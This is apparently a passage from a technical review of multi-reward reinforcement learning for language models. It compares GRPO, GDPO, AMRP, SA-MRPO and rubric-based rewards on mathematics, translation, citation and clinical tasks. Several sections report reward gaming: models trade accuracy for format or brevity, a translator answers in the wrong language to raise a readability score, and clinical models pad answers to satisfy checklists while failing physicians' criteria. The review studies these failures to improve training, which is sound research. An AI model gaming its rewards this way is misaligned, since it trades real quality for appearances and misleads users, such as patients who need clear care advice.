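Language models can also learn an easier objective instead of a harder one because of how trainers combine the rewards. When trainers apply GRPO's formula to the summed rewards, two responses with equal totals get the same advantage, even if they met different objectives.

### What the total hides

Suppose a model writes eight responses to one mathematics problem and can earn 1 point for a correct answer and 1 point for using the required tags. One response is correct but lacks the tags, four have the tags but are wrong, and three have neither. The first five responses each score 1 in total and the other three score 0, so the mean is 0.625 and the standard deviation is 0.484. The correct response therefore gets the same advantage as the four wrong ones with tags, 0.77, while the remaining three get −1.29.

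Training therefore reinforces five responses equally, and four of them are well-formatted wrong answers. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation treat both rewards alike, so each advantage splits exactly into a part from correctness and a part from format:

| Response | Number | From correctness | From format | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, no tags | 1 | +1.81 | −1.03 | +0.77 |
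| Wrong, tags | 4 | −0.26 | +1.03 | +0.77 |
| Wrong, no tags | 3 | −0.26 | −1.03 | −1.29 |

The correctness signal is still present, but it is smaller than the format signal. Ignoring signs, the format parts add up to 8.3 over the eight responses, and the correctness parts add up to 3.6.

Giving correctness more weight breaks the tie, but training can still reinforce wrong answers. If a correct answer is worth w points, the mean reward is (w + 4)/8, and a well-formatted wrong answer stays above the mean until w reaches 4. With w = 2, the correct response gets an advantage of 1.89 and each well-formatted wrong one still gets 0.38.

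The tie also disappears once every response has tags, because format then has no effect within the group. Ties can therefore delay progress on correctness, but they don't cause a lasting loss without another factor, such as correct answers becoming too rare to sample.

Liu and colleagues give a smaller example with two rollouts and two rewards, each worth 0 or 1. Whether the totals are 0 and 1, 0 and 2, or 1 and 2, the advantages are −0.71 and +0.71. They argue that totals of 0 and 2 should produce a stronger signal than 0 and 1, because the better rollout earned both rewards. With three rollouts, every advantage can be zero even though both rewards vary within the group. This happens when two rollouts earn only the first reward and the third earns only the second, so that every total is 1.

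In a plain-language summary for the 2026 ICML conference, Liu and colleagues write that an accurate but wordy response can receive the same score as a brief but wrong one. Their main experiment used these two objectives, accuracy and brevity.

### A length limit on competition mathematics

Liu and colleagues trained DeepSeek-R1-1.5B, DeepSeek-R1-7B and Qwen3-4B-Instruct for 500 steps on a collection of 40,000 competition-level problems. The models wrote 16 responses per problem, each up to 8,000 tokens long. A response earned 1 point for a correct answer and another for being at most 4,000 tokens long.

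In the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the length reward came close to its maximum within about 100 steps, while correctness dipped. Correctness then recovered, but began to fall again after about 400 steps. During this second decline, the longest responses in each batch were growing sharply, which suggests unstable training more than continued optimization for short responses.

The table gives accuracy before and after training on the summed reward.

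| Benchmark | 1.5B before | 1.5B after | 7B before | 7B after | Qwen3 4B before | Qwen3 4B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 84.3 | 83.6 | 93.6 | 94.1 | 94.6 | 93.9 |
| AIME | 29.8 | 23.1 | 55.4 | 50.2 | 63.7 | 54.6 |
| AMC | 62.0 | 64.5 | 82.9 | 83.8 | 84.5 | 85.2 |
| Minerva | 38.4 | 43.5 | 49.8 | 53.2 | 50.7 | 52.4 |
| Olympiad | 44.1 | 44.3 | 58.2 | 60.2 | 65.7 | 66.8 |

Average accuracy over the five benchmarks barely changed for the two DeepSeek models and fell by 1.3 points for Qwen3. The substantial losses were all on AIME, a difficult American math competition. Before training, between 71% and 92% of the models' AIME responses exceeded the 4,000-token limit, so the models had to change most on that benchmark.

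Shortening answers may require some loss of accuracy, but the smallest model lost more than necessary. When Liu and colleagues standardized each reward separately before adding them, this model scored 29.4% on AIME instead of 23.1%, and fewer of its responses were too long. The two larger models also did better with this method, but they still scored below their untrained versions.

Wang and colleagues found a larger loss of accuracy under a stricter length limit. They trained a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model with a length reward that reached zero at 2,048 tokens, and repeated the training with different random seeds. Average accuracy on four benchmarks fell from 47.8% to 33.2%, with a standard deviation of 0.7 points between seeds. Accuracy fell from 50.0% to 8.3% on AIME and from 62.6% to 45.8% on AMC, but changed by less than a point on MATH-500 and Minerva.

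The average response in that experiment shrank from 2,212 tokens to 834. Standardizing the rewards separately shortened responses further, to an average of 487 tokens, with an accuracy of 42.6%. Much of the loss was therefore avoidable. This is one of the better-replicated cases of collapse. *Think Right* (2025) describes a similar pattern in an initial experiment, where simply favoring shorter responses sharply reduced both length and accuracy.

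### Lowering the weight of the easy reward

To test whether giving brevity less weight would help, Liu and colleagues kept the weight of correctness at 1 and trained the 7-billion-parameter model with length weights of 1, 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25. The share of overlong AIME responses shifted by less than half a percentage point at 0.75 and 0.5, and clearly increased only at 0.25. They conclude that when one objective is much easier than another, adjusting the weights moderately does not reliably change which one the model optimizes.

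One possible reason is the way GRPO calculates advantages. When every response in a group has the same correctness score, only the length reward affects the advantages, and dividing by the standard deviation cancels its weight. A weight of 0.25 then produces the same push toward brevity as a weight of 1. The weight matters only in groups that contain both right and wrong answers.

This is probably not the full explanation. Liu and colleagues used the sampling method from *DAPO*, which may have discarded many of the groups where the weight cancels. The share of overlong responses also changed little when they standardized the rewards separately, which stops the weight from cancelling within a group. A pass-or-fail length limit may also be so easy to meet that its reward reaches the maximum even with a small weight, given enough training.

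The sweep is better evidence about brevity than about accuracy. When Yuan and colleagues doubled the relative weight of accuracy, accuracy fell less, while format and length stayed near 97%.

### Reward-profile collapse

Yuan and colleagues describe two stages of reward-profile collapse, their term for the loss of information about separate rewards. In "profile aliasing", responses with different sets of scores, or profiles, earn the same total. In "shortcut lock-in", an easy profile comes to dominate the rollouts, leaving few good examples of the harder objective to learn from. Every weighted sum gives some different profiles the same total, so aliasing does not guarantee lock-in.

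Their clearest example is the run described earlier, in which the total reward rose while accuracy fell. Between steps 35 and 40, the format and length rewards together rose by 0.70, from 1.187 to 1.883 out of a possible 2, while accuracy fell by 0.17. The total would have fallen only if accuracy had been weighted more than four times as heavily as each of the other two rewards.

The model was Qwen3-4B-Instruct, which made one pass through 10,000 problems and wrote eight responses to each. It lost the largest share of its accuracy on the harder benchmarks:

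| Benchmark | Before training | After training | Share of accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 86.4 | 72.0 | 17% |
| AMC | 55.3 | 33.8 | 39% |
| AIME | 26.0 | 6.8 | 74% |

A response earned the full length point if it used no more than 2,800 tokens, and lost the point gradually between there and 3,000, where generation stopped. A response that ran into the limit usually lost the format point too, because it ended before closing its tags. Finishing in time therefore raised two of the three rewards, but the untrained model rarely managed it on AIME. Average response length then dropped sharply, and the model cut reasoning that it could have kept without losing any of the length reward.

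Yuan and colleagues found a similar pattern in question answering with citations. They gave two models three retrieved passages per question and weighted answer correctness and citation quality equally in the reward. The questions came from ASQA, which contains ambiguous factual questions, and ELI5, which contains questions that call for longer explanations.

| Model and questions | Correctness before | Correctness after | Citations before | Citations after |
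|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B, ASQA | 52.1 | 58.8 | 57.9 | 82.8 |
| Qwen3 4B, ELI5 | 22.2 | 18.0 | 39.0 | 44.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, ASQA | 45.8 | 60.0 | 54.7 | 90.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, ELI5 | 21.7 | 14.8 | 38.9 | 71.7 |

Both objectives improved on ASQA, but correctness fell on ELI5. In one response, the model cited a document that named the right person, Rob Davies, but it described a government department and never gave his name.

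The Llama result on ELI5 was avoidable. When the reward weights adapted during training, the same model scored higher on both criteria, reaching 65.3 for correctness and 77.0 for citations. Yuan and colleagues trained each configuration once and tested it on 200 ELI5 questions. Chance could explain Qwen's four-point drop, but is unlikely to explain a gap of 50 points.

### Runs in which accuracy held up

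Summing the rewards lowered accuracy only slightly when Yuan and colleagues trained the same Qwen model on the same mathematics rewards with PPO, the older method that uses a second network to predict the score. Average accuracy was 54.3%, 1.6 points below the untrained model. The next table compares PPO with the two versions of GRPO, all with fixed equal weights.

| Training | Accuracy | Format | Length | Average of the three |
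|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.9 | 25.6 | 56.4 | 46.0 |
| PPO | 54.3 | 53.5 | 55.8 | 54.5 |
| GRPO on the total | 37.5 | 94.4 | 94.2 | 75.4 |
| GRPO, rewards standardized separately | 52.5 | 86.2 | 85.8 | 74.9 |

PPO kept accuracy high but did not improve the length score. It may have avoided the damage only because it made less progress on the easy objectives. A fairer test would compare the accuracy of PPO and GRPO when they reach the same format and length scores.

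The last two rows have nearly the same average, but one model is 15 points more accurate than the other. The average barely reflects this difference, just as GRPO does not distinguish a correct response without tags from a wrong one with them.

DeepSeek-Math-7B-Base, a weaker model, improved in accuracy from 8.5% to 15.9% under fixed equal weights, while its format score rose from 19.9 to 97.8. The accuracy gains came from MATH-500 and AMC, and its AIME accuracy fell from 0.6% to zero. The model had little skill at hard problems to lose. Better formatting may also have helped it get credit for solutions it could already produce, because the accuracy reward depended on extracting a final answer, but Yuan and colleagues did not test this.

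There was also no visible neglect in a third setting, where the rewards tend to rise together. A learned judge scored responses for helpfulness, correctness and coherence. With fixed weights, Qwen's three scores rose from 55–63 to 77–81, and adaptive weights added less than a point to each. Because the same judge supplied the training rewards and the final scores, the experiment cannot show whether the responses were actually better.

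The best-replicated counterexample comes from Liu and colleagues, who trained two models to use external tools and averaged five runs for each. Training on the summed reward raised the 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 17.9% to 30.2% and its share of correctly formatted responses from 4.7% to 76.3%. The 3-billion-parameter model also improved on both measures. Correct formatting may have helped here because software must be able to read a tool call to run it.

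Liang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies*, also found little harm from summing rewards. They trained three small models on multiple-choice science questions and tested them on two benchmarks. On ScienceQA, the share of well-formatted responses rose by at least 55 percentage points for every model, and accuracy improved by 1 to 3 points. On the harder GPQA, accuracy changed by less than a point for two models and fell from 33.9% to 29.9% for the third. Guessing among GPQA's four options would score about 25%, so accuracy had little room to fall.

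### Ties or unequal influence?

Training can neglect one reward even without ties between reward profiles. In *MO-GRPO*, Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) trained models to translate English into easily readable Japanese, scoring translation accuracy and readability separately. Both scores are continuous, so exact ties should be rare. Yet GRPO raised readability and lowered translation accuracy in all three models they tested. In the Llama model, readability rose from 0.67 to 0.90 while accuracy fell from 0.65 to 0.60.

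Larger groups did not help either. With two responses per prompt, one of the models finished with a translation accuracy of 0.67 and a readability of 0.77. With six, the scores were 0.64 and 0.87. If coarse advantages were the main problem, comparing more responses should have helped. Instead, accuracy fell and readability rose, though both differences are small.

Ichihara and colleagues attribute the imbalance to variance. They proved that, for very large groups, the correlation between reward i and the GRPO advantage is

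(σᵢ² + Xᵢ) / (σσᵢ)

where σᵢ is the standard deviation of reward i, σ is that of the total, and Xᵢ is the sum of the reward's covariances with the other rewards. If the rewards are unrelated, this reduces to σᵢ/σ, so the reward that varies most has the most influence. Positive covariances raise the correlation, which fits the results for helpfulness, correctness and coherence.

The same formula applies to a single group if its terms are calculated from that group. In the group of eight, the standard deviation is 0.33 for correctness and 0.50 for format, and their covariance is −0.0625. The correlation with the advantage is 0.29 for correctness and 0.77 for format. A pass-or-fail reward varies most when half the responses pass, so format should have the most influence partway through learning and lose that influence as nearly all responses come to pass. This could explain a temporary dip in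 correctness like the one Liu and colleagues saw.

High variance in a reward can come from noise rather than from an easy objective. In a simulation by Ichihara and colleagues, three rewards favored the same choices on average, but random noise made one vary much more than the others. GRPO raised the two steadier rewards slowly or not at all.

In the tool-use experiments of Liu and colleagues, format was the neglected objective. Their correctness reward ran from −3 to 3 and their format reward from 0 to 1. When they removed the division by the standard deviation, the 1.5-billion-parameter model still reached 29.3% accuracy, but none of its responses had the correct format. The division normally boosts groups in which only format varies. Without it, those groups probably had too little influence compared with groups in which correctness varied, because the correctness reward had a much wider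 range.

### Faulty rewards

Another, simpler explanation for the translation results is that the readability score was easy to exploit. The Llama model sometimes raised its score by answering in English instead of Japanese. When Ichihara and colleagues trained Llama to translate into Chinese, the share of outputs that were not in Chinese rose from 14.7% to 68.7%. When they added a large penalty for using the wrong language, only 1.2% of outputs were not in Chinese after GRPO training, and translation accuracy ended slightly above its starting level instead of well below it.

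Standardizing the rewards separately, without the penalty, reduced the share to 5.6%. Repairing the reward and changing how the rewards were combined both helped, so the faulty measure and the unequal influence both seem to have contributed in this case.

Verma reports a similar case in a search agent rewarded with a weighted sum of answer quality and support from the retrieved text, minus penalties for excessive, repeated or malformed searches. Between steps 500 and 1,000, the training score rose to about 0.50, but exact-match accuracy on held-out questions fell from 26.8% to 19.9%. Verma attributes the decline to the reward, because wrong answers could still earn credit for good behavior. The evidence is limited because the correctness-only run also collapsed, and Verma notes that some evaluations of the search agent conflict.

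### Lost reasoning and rare successes

The clearest losses in mathematics came from runs with a length reward, and they were largest on problems where the untrained models wrote long solutions. A format reward alone did much less harm on the science questions and in DeepSeek-R1-Zero. The brevity reward in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* was largely harmless, but it was used on grade-school problems that need less reasoning. This pattern fits the earlier hypothesis that the outcome depends on whether the easy behavior helps or hinders the hard one.

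The chance of recovery may depend on how often the model still samples a correct answer. By the earlier rough calculation, nearly half of Yuan and colleagues' groups of eight would have contained no correct answer at step 40. With groups of 16, that share would have been 22%. Liu and colleagues used groups of 16 and trained for 500 steps, which may be why correctness recovered in their run. But their model, data and length limit also differed, so the comparison does not show which factor made the difference.

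## Changing reward weights during training and making easy rewards conditional

Trainers have tried to prevent collapse by putting the rewards on a common scale before adding them, by changing the weights during training, and by withholding the easy reward until a response meets the hard objective. All three methods have raised accuracy in experiments, but they have often made formatting somewhat worse or responses somewhat longer.

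### Standardizing each reward separately

GRPO adds the rewards and then standardizes the total. GDPO, the method that Liu and colleagues propose, reverses the order. For each reward k, it computes

Aₖ = (rₖ − mean(rₖ)) / std(rₖ)

within the group of rollouts for one question, and then adds the results, with weights if the trainer wants them. It also standardizes these sums over the whole batch, so that updates don't grow with the number of rewards. Without that last step, some runs failed to converge.

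The table applies GDPO to the earlier group of eight responses, leaving out the batch step, which only rescales the sums.

| Response | Number | From correctness | From format | GDPO sum | GRPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, no tags | 1 | +2.65 | −1.00 | +1.65 | +0.77 |
| Wrong, tags | 4 | −0.38 | +1.00 | +0.62 | +0.77 |
| Wrong, no tags | 3 | −0.38 | −1.00 | −1.38 | −1.29 |

The correct response no longer ties with the four well-formatted wrong ones, because dividing by the small standard deviation of correctness magnifies a rare success. But training still reinforces those four, since their advantage turns negative only if correctness has more than 2.65 times the weight of format, compared with 4 times under GRPO.

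GDPO still leaves some ties. In the earlier example, three rollouts each earn one of two rewards, so every rollout's two standardized rewards are exact opposites. With equal weights they cancel and the tie remains, although Liu and colleagues present this as a case that GDPO resolves.

In tool-use experiments, averaged over five runs, GDPO raised accuracy from GRPO's 30.2% to 32.8% for the smaller model and from 39.2% to 40.9% for the larger one, and format improved too. A 7-billion-parameter model was also trained to write code, with rewards for passing tests, brevity and running without errors. Pass rates were about the same as with GRPO, but overlong responses and bugs were less common on all four benchmarks. GDPO did not change which objective the model learned first. In the mathematics runs, correctness still dipped early on, but then recovered further than with GRPO.

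Results from other groups are less uniform. On science questions, Liang and colleagues found that GDPO changed three small models' overall scores by +3.5, +0.1 and −0.7 points relative to summing the rewards. When they went from one reward to three on tool use, correctness dropped clearly under GDPO but stayed fairly stable with summed rewards. However, format and length improved less with summed rewards. Wang and colleagues found that GDPO did much better than GRPO under their strict length limit, but their GRPO runs also included a format reward and a penalty for departing from a reference model, so standardization may not explain the whole gap.

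GDPO needs almost no extra computation. Its main drawback is that it gives every reward the same spread within a group, even if that reward is nearly saturated or mostly noise.

### Weights that follow the scores

Adaptive Multi-Reward Projection (AMRP), the main remedy that Yuan and colleagues propose, recalculates the weights during training. It keeps a running average mᵢ of each reward and combines three signals:

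- Shortfall: Sᵢ = softplus(kₛ(m̄ − mᵢ)), where m̄ is the average of all the mᵢ. This is large for a reward that lags behind the others.
- Volatility: Vᵢ = 1 + λσᵢ/mᵢ, where σᵢ is the reward's standard deviation. This is large for a reward that varies a lot relative to its average.
- Progress: Pᵢ = softplus(−kₚΔᵢ), where Δᵢ is the latest change in mᵢ. This is large for a reward that is stagnating or falling.

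The softplus function, log(1 + eˣ), turns any number into a positive one. The trainer chooses kₛ, kₚ and λ, which were 5, 5 and 1 in the mathematics experiments. With K rewards, the weight of reward i is

wᵢ = K SᵢVᵢPᵢ / (S₁V₁P₁ + … + SₖVₖPₖ)

Suppose accuracy, format and length are pass-or-fail rewards whose averages are holding steady, at 0.25 for accuracy and 0.95 for each of the others. Accuracy then gets a weight of 2.73 and the others get 0.14 each, a ratio of about 20 to 1. Yuan and colleagues tried a much smaller, fixed change that doubled accuracy's relative weight.

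The accuracies given earlier for the 4-billion-parameter model, 37.5% under fixed weights and 60.7% under AMRP, each come from a single run. Two of the AMRP runs were nearly repeats, since they differed only in their starting weights and AMRP replaced the weights after every step. One reached 60.7% accuracy and a format score of 70.2, the other 57.4% and 78.1. Eleven other AMRP settings gave accuracies between 54.5% and 59.1%. The gain over fixed weights is therefore much larger than the apparent variation between runs, although 60.7% is the best of the results.

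The evidence that AMRP needs all three signals is weaker. Removing any one of them lowered accuracy to between 56.3% and 57.1%, which is within the range of the other settings. The progress signal also has little effect on the weights at these settings, since a drop of 0.02 in a reward's running average raises its weight by only about 7% before rescaling.

AMRP also worked in other experiments. With DeepSeek-Math-7B, it raised accuracy from 15.9% to 18.6%, while format and length stayed within a point of their fixed-weight scores. In question answering with citations, it improved both correctness and citation quality for both models and both sets of questions. Adding AMRP to GDPO raised accuracy on mathematics from 52.5% to 57.2%, but lowered the format score from 86.2 to 66.4.

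Yuan and colleagues tested two versions of DRBO, an earlier method that competes with their own. One version gives more weight to rewards with low scores, and the other to rewards that have recently improved. On mathematics with the 4-billion-parameter model, both versions beat fixed weights on accuracy, format and length. But with DeepSeek-Math-7B, the second version cut the length score from 97.8 to 45.7 while raising accuracy by half a point, and in the citation experiments it lowered citation quality for both models.

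### Which score should count?

AMRP raised accuracy but lowered the equal-weight average from 75.4 to 66.8. The model reasoned for longer on hard problems, and more responses hit the token limit. A response that hits the limit usually loses both the format point and the length point, so the average counts one event twice. The average of accuracy and format alone is nearly the same for both methods, at 65.5 for AMRP and 65.9 for fixed weights.

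Accuracy is the natural measure for someone who wants to solve as many problems as possible within 3,000 tokens, the limit at which the tests stopped every response. If software has to read the answers, the share of responses that are both correct and well formatted is a better measure. Yuan and colleagues do not report that share, but their scores on each benchmark imply that it is at least 39% for AMRP and at most 38% for fixed weights, so AMRP does better on this measure despite its lower average.

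The comparison with DRBO is closer. For the version that follows recent improvement, the share is between 47% and 51%, while AMRP's could be as high as 61%. On the separate scores, AMRP is better than fixed weights if a point of accuracy is worth more than 2.1 points of format or length, but better than this version of DRBO only if it is worth more than 5.4 points.

### Discounting saturated rewards

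SA-MRPO, the method that Wang and colleagues propose, starts from GDPO and reduces the weight of rewards that are close to their maximum. It measures saturation as

s = (batch average − minimum) / (maximum − minimum)

and multiplies the reward's weight by (1 − s)^γ, where the trainer chooses γ. Setting γ to 0 gives GDPO again.

Suppose 95% of the rollouts in a batch have correct tags and 25% have correct answers. With γ = 0.75, the factor is 0.11 for format and 0.81 for correctness. If our group of eight belonged to that batch, the advantage of the well-formatted wrong answers would fall from 0.62 to −0.20 before the final standardization. It becomes negative once γ exceeds 0.36. Wang and colleagues derive a general formula for this threshold, but point out that a sign change for one rollout does not necessarily reverse the whole update.

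They trained a 7-billion-parameter model under the strict length limit, three times for each of several values of γ. The table gives average rewards on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Training | Correctness | Length |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.327 | 0.419 |
| GDPO | 0.448 | 0.997 |
| SA-MRPO, γ = 0.25 | 0.476 | 0.986 |
| SA-MRPO, γ = 0.5 | 0.485 | 0.966 |
| SA-MRPO, γ = 0.75 | 0.533 | 0.923 |
| SA-MRPO, γ = 1 | 0.540 | 0.899 |

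Raising γ steadily increases correctness and reduces brevity. The last step, from 0.75 to 1, gains little correctness for the brevity it loses.

On four outside benchmarks, SA-MRPO with γ = 0.75 averaged 49.9% over two runs, compared with 42.6% for GDPO over three runs and 47.8% for the untrained model. SA-MRPO's accuracy on AIME still fell from 50.0% to 28.3%, but gains on easier benchmarks made up for it. The trained model's average response also fell from 2,212 tokens to 856.

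Wang and colleagues compared these results with their own implementations of three other methods from 2026. SAW, which gives more weight to rewards that vary a lot relative to their average, reached 47.4% with responses of almost the same length as SA-MRPO's. The 2.5-point gap between the two is not much larger than the standard deviation between runs, which was about 2 points for each method. DVAO, which sets weights by reward variance, scored 40.0%, and GD²PO, which masks conflicting advantages, scored 39.5%. Both did worse than GDPO in this comparison, though their inventors might have tuned them differently.

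SA-MRPO was less clearly useful for writing code, where the rewards covered passing tests and running without errors. It passed more tests than GDPO on three of four benchmarks, by 0.6 to 2.3 points, but more of its programs failed to run on two of those three. On the fourth, it did worse on both measures.

### When a larger weight has little effect

Raising an objective's weight helps only if the rollouts provide a signal for it. In *Multi-Task GRPO*, Ramesh, Ji and colleagues (2026) measured this problem in a 3-billion-parameter model trained on arithmetic puzzles, logic puzzles and ARC puzzles, which require inferring a rule from examples. A rule based only on scores put nearly all the weight on whichever task scored worst and almost ignored the arithmetic puzzles. To prevent this, they based each task's weight on its recent improvement as well as its score.

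The new rule gave ARC an average weight of about 0.80, but ARC made up only about 45% of the prompts that produced a gradient. In many ARC groups, every rollout received the same reward, so they produced no gradient. The gap would be this large if ARC prompts produced a gradient about a fifth as often as the others.

Ramesh and colleagues fixed this with a sampler that draws extra prompts from tasks with many silent groups and discards those groups. It keeps sampling until the remaining batch matches the intended weights or it reaches a limit. The table shows what each part contributed. DAPO also discards silent groups, but it does not control each task's share of the batch.

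| Training | Worst task | Average |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 30.3 | 52.0 |
| GRPO with adaptive weights | 41.9 | 43.9 |
| DAPO | 52.6 | 65.2 |
| New sampler, equal weights | 54.6 | 68.9 |

Adaptive weights alone improved performance on the worst task but lowered the average by 8 points. Combining them with the sampler raised the worst task to 58.8%. Discarding silent groups, without adaptive weights, gave most of the improvement over GRPO. The full method took about 10% longer per step than DAPO, but brought the worst task to 50% in 39 hours instead of 98.

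### Paying for the easy objective only after the hard one

A conditional reward pays for the easy objective only if the response reaches some threshold t on the hard one:

easy reward = r_easy if r_hard ≥ t, and 0 otherwise

If a response earns its length point only when its answer is correct, a wrong answer earns 0, a long correct one earns 1 and a short correct one earns 2. No wrong answer can then outscore a correct one. In the group of eight, making the format point conditional in the same way would leave only the correct response with a reward, giving it an advantage of 2.65 and the other seven −0.38.

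Liu and colleagues tested a conditional length reward on their 7-billion-parameter model. The table shows AIME accuracy and the share of responses over the 4,000-token limit.

| Training | Length reward | Accuracy | Over the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 55.4 | 85.6 |
| GRPO | Unconditional | 50.2 | 2.1 |
| GRPO | Conditional | 53.3 | 29.2 |
| GDPO | Unconditional | 53.1 | 0.2 |
| GDPO | Conditional | 57.7 | 12.3 |

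GDPO with the condition is the only trained version in the table that did better than the untrained model on AIME, and it kept most of the gain in brevity. Under GRPO, the condition raised accuracy by 3 points on AIME but lowered it by about a point on three of the other four benchmarks and left the fourth unchanged. Averaged over all five benchmarks, the condition raised GDPO's accuracy from 68.9% to 70.3% and left GRPO's at 68.3%. Liu and colleagues report repeated runs only for tool use, so differences of a point or two here could be due to chance.

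The condition also made the effects of changing the weights more predictable. Unlike the moderate reductions described earlier, each reduction in the weight of the conditional length reward tended to let more responses exceed the limit.

If the easy reward is given only for correct answers, the model learns nothing about the easy objective from problems it never solves. This may be why overlong responses increased most on AIME, the hardest benchmark. Such a condition can also be circular. If the grading program needs format tags to find the answer, the model has to learn the format before it can earn any reward for correctness, so the format reward cannot depend on a correct answer.

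Multiplying the rewards is stricter still, because a correct answer without tags also earns nothing. When Liang and colleagues did this with Qwen2.5-1.5B on GPQA, the share of well-formatted responses rose only from 37.3% to 38.0%, whereas it reached 77.5% when they added the rewards. Accuracy was 27.9% either way. Multiplying worked better for DeepSeek-R1-1.5B, where it raised the share of responses both correct and well formatted to 9.6%, compared with 6.3% for adding.

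### A separate policy for each reward

Liang and colleagues' own method, PRISM, trains a separate "positive" policy for each reward instead of combining the rewards into a single training signal. It also trains one "negative" policy, which learns from responses that fail on any reward. All the policies use the same language model, each with its own learned prefix. To choose the next token, PRISM adds up the positive policies' scores for each possible token, using adjustable weights, and subtracts a multiple of the negative policy's score.

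PRISM produced a higher share of responses that were both correct and well formatted than any rival method, for all three models and on both science benchmarks, but its lead varied widely. On GPQA, the share was 28.4% for DeepSeek-R1-1.5B, compared with 9.6% for the best rival, and 28.6% for Qwen2.5-3B, compared with 27.5%. The paper reports an overall lead of 8.0 points for Qwen2.5-1.5B, but this seems to include an arithmetic error. PRISM's three GPQA scores average 47.6, while the results table gives 58.5. Correcting the average reduces the lead to 2.6 points.

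A trainer can change PRISM's reward weights without retraining the model. In a tool-use test, raising the weight of correctness, format or length improved the corresponding measure each time. But memory and computation grow with the number of policies, and two rewards require three policies at every token. The positive policies also update the same underlying model, so their gradients can still conflict.

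### Low scores that training cannot raise

Adaptive weighting relies on the assumption that an objective with a low or unsteady score can still improve, but the score may be low because the objective is noisy or out of reach. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that training may not be able to close the gap between a reward's average and its maximum.

Noise is a serious problem for AMRP's rule. Suppose accuracy averages 0.5 and format 0.95, and a third reward is given at random to 5% of responses. If none of the averages is changing, the random reward has both the largest shortfall and the largest volatility, and AMRP gives it 89% of the weight. Even after allowing for how little it varies, it has about four times as much influence on the total as accuracy. SA-MRPO with γ = 0.75 is less extreme but still gives it 58% of the weight. DRBO's preference for objectives that have recently improved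 would avoid this problem, but it can also give too little weight to an objective that has stalled.

An unattainable objective does less damage when several rewards score the same response, because a reward that no response earns adds nothing to the advantages. It does more damage when the objectives are separate tasks, because a larger weight then means sampling more problems from a task the model cannot learn. Ramesh and colleagues' sampler would generate even more rollouts to look for useful groups, although it stops after a fixed number of rounds.

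To test one kind of noise, Wang and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model on correctness and length, and set the length reward to zero for 10% or 30% of responses, regardless of their actual length. Without corruption, training raised correctness by 9.9 to 11.7 points, depending on the method. Corrupting the length reward for 10% of responses changed the results by less than half a point. The table shows how much correctness each method lost at 30%.

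| Method | Points lost |
|---|---|
| GDPO | 5.9 |
| SAW | 2.3 |
| DVAO | 10.2 |
| SA-MRPO, γ = 0.25 | 2.7 |
| SA-MRPO, γ = 0.75 | 2.1 |

DVAO lost nearly all its gain from training, while SA-MRPO kept most of its gain. Each figure comes from one run, so the smaller differences may not be meaningful. The corruption affected the easy reward, which was for length. Even a model that always gave short responses would average only about 0.7 on the corrupted reward, so the discount would stop at about 0.41 instead of approaching zero. The experiment did not test a hard objective that is noisy or impossible to improve, where reweighting could waste the most effort.

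## Checklists in which easy criteria offset a critical failure

Most of the language models discussed so far were trained on two or three rewards. For a medical question or an essay, no program can check the answer, so trainers often use a checklist, sometimes with 30 or more criteria. A response can fail the criterion that matters most and still get most of the points.

### Rubric rewards

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, describe the usual method. For each question, a language model writes a rubric, which here is a checklist of 7 to 20 weighted criteria. During training, a second model, called the judge, marks each response against every criterion. If cᵢ is 1 when the response meets criterion i and 0 when it does not, the reward is

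r = (w₁c₁ + … + wₖcₖ) / (w₁ + … + wₖ)

In their experiments, an essential criterion had a weight of 1, an important one 0.7 and an optional one 0.3. Four optional criteria could therefore outweigh an essential one.

Gunjal and colleagues also tried giving the judge the whole checklist and asking for a single rating from 1 to 10. This worked better overall than the weighted sum, which they say can be brittle.

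### The compensation argument

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* applies the reasoning behind the earlier allocation rule to weighted checklists. Its argument has three premises:

- Each criterion pays a fixed rate. If the model meets criterion i with probability pᵢ, the expected reward is the sum of the wᵢpᵢ divided by the total weight. Raising pᵢ by one percentage point adds the same amount whatever else the response contains.
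- Criteria differ in cost, and their weights need not reflect this.
- The model maximizes its expected reward.

If all three hold, the model should learn to meet the easy criteria first, and it can use them to offset failing a hard one. One training question came from someone with neck and abdominal pain after a car accident. Its rubric had 32 criteria with a total weight of 233. Listing urgent warning signs was worth 10 points, and stating that the pain followed a car accident, which the user had just said, was worth 8.

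The fixed rate is only an approximation. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studies judges that give each criterion a continuous score. It defines a criterion's gain as the average score of responses that meet it minus the average score of those that don't, and shows that the criterion's influence on the expected reward is its weight times its gain. For one judge, the gains had a mean of 22 and a standard deviation of about 9, so a criterion one standard deviation above the mean counted about two and a half times as much as one with the same weight a standard deviation below it. Equalizing the gains reduced the share of response groups that the judge ranked entirely correctly from 75.3% to 70.3%.

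Like the allocation rule, this argument about the objective does not prove what happens in training. It explains the order in which a learner picks up the criteria better than it explains a decline in quality. An answer becomes worse than it was before training only if the easy additions also do some damage, such as making the important advice harder to find.

### The clinical experiment

The researchers trained 4-billion- and 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 models on medical questions from RubricHub, a public collection of questions and rubrics. They used GRPO for 300 steps, with eight responses per question, and repeated the main runs with three random seeds. One model judged the responses during training, and another, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, scored the results.

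Two scores come from HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations. The first, coverage, uses criteria written for each conversation, much like the training rubrics. The second, appropriateness, uses criteria written by practicing physicians and not used in training. One example is whether an answer clearly tells the user to seek emergency care.

As described earlier, training the smaller model on the weighted sum raised coverage but cut appropriateness by more than half. Appropriateness scores were between 24.3 and 28.4 across the three seeds. Much of the fall came within the first 50 steps. In the larger model, appropriateness fell from 62.5 to 29.5.

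Answers from the smaller model grew from about 3,000 to 11,700 characters. When a user wrote only "My baby has a fever," the trained model replied with 10,890 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria. One criterion was that a referral should not be so wordy that it could distract the user from seeking care.

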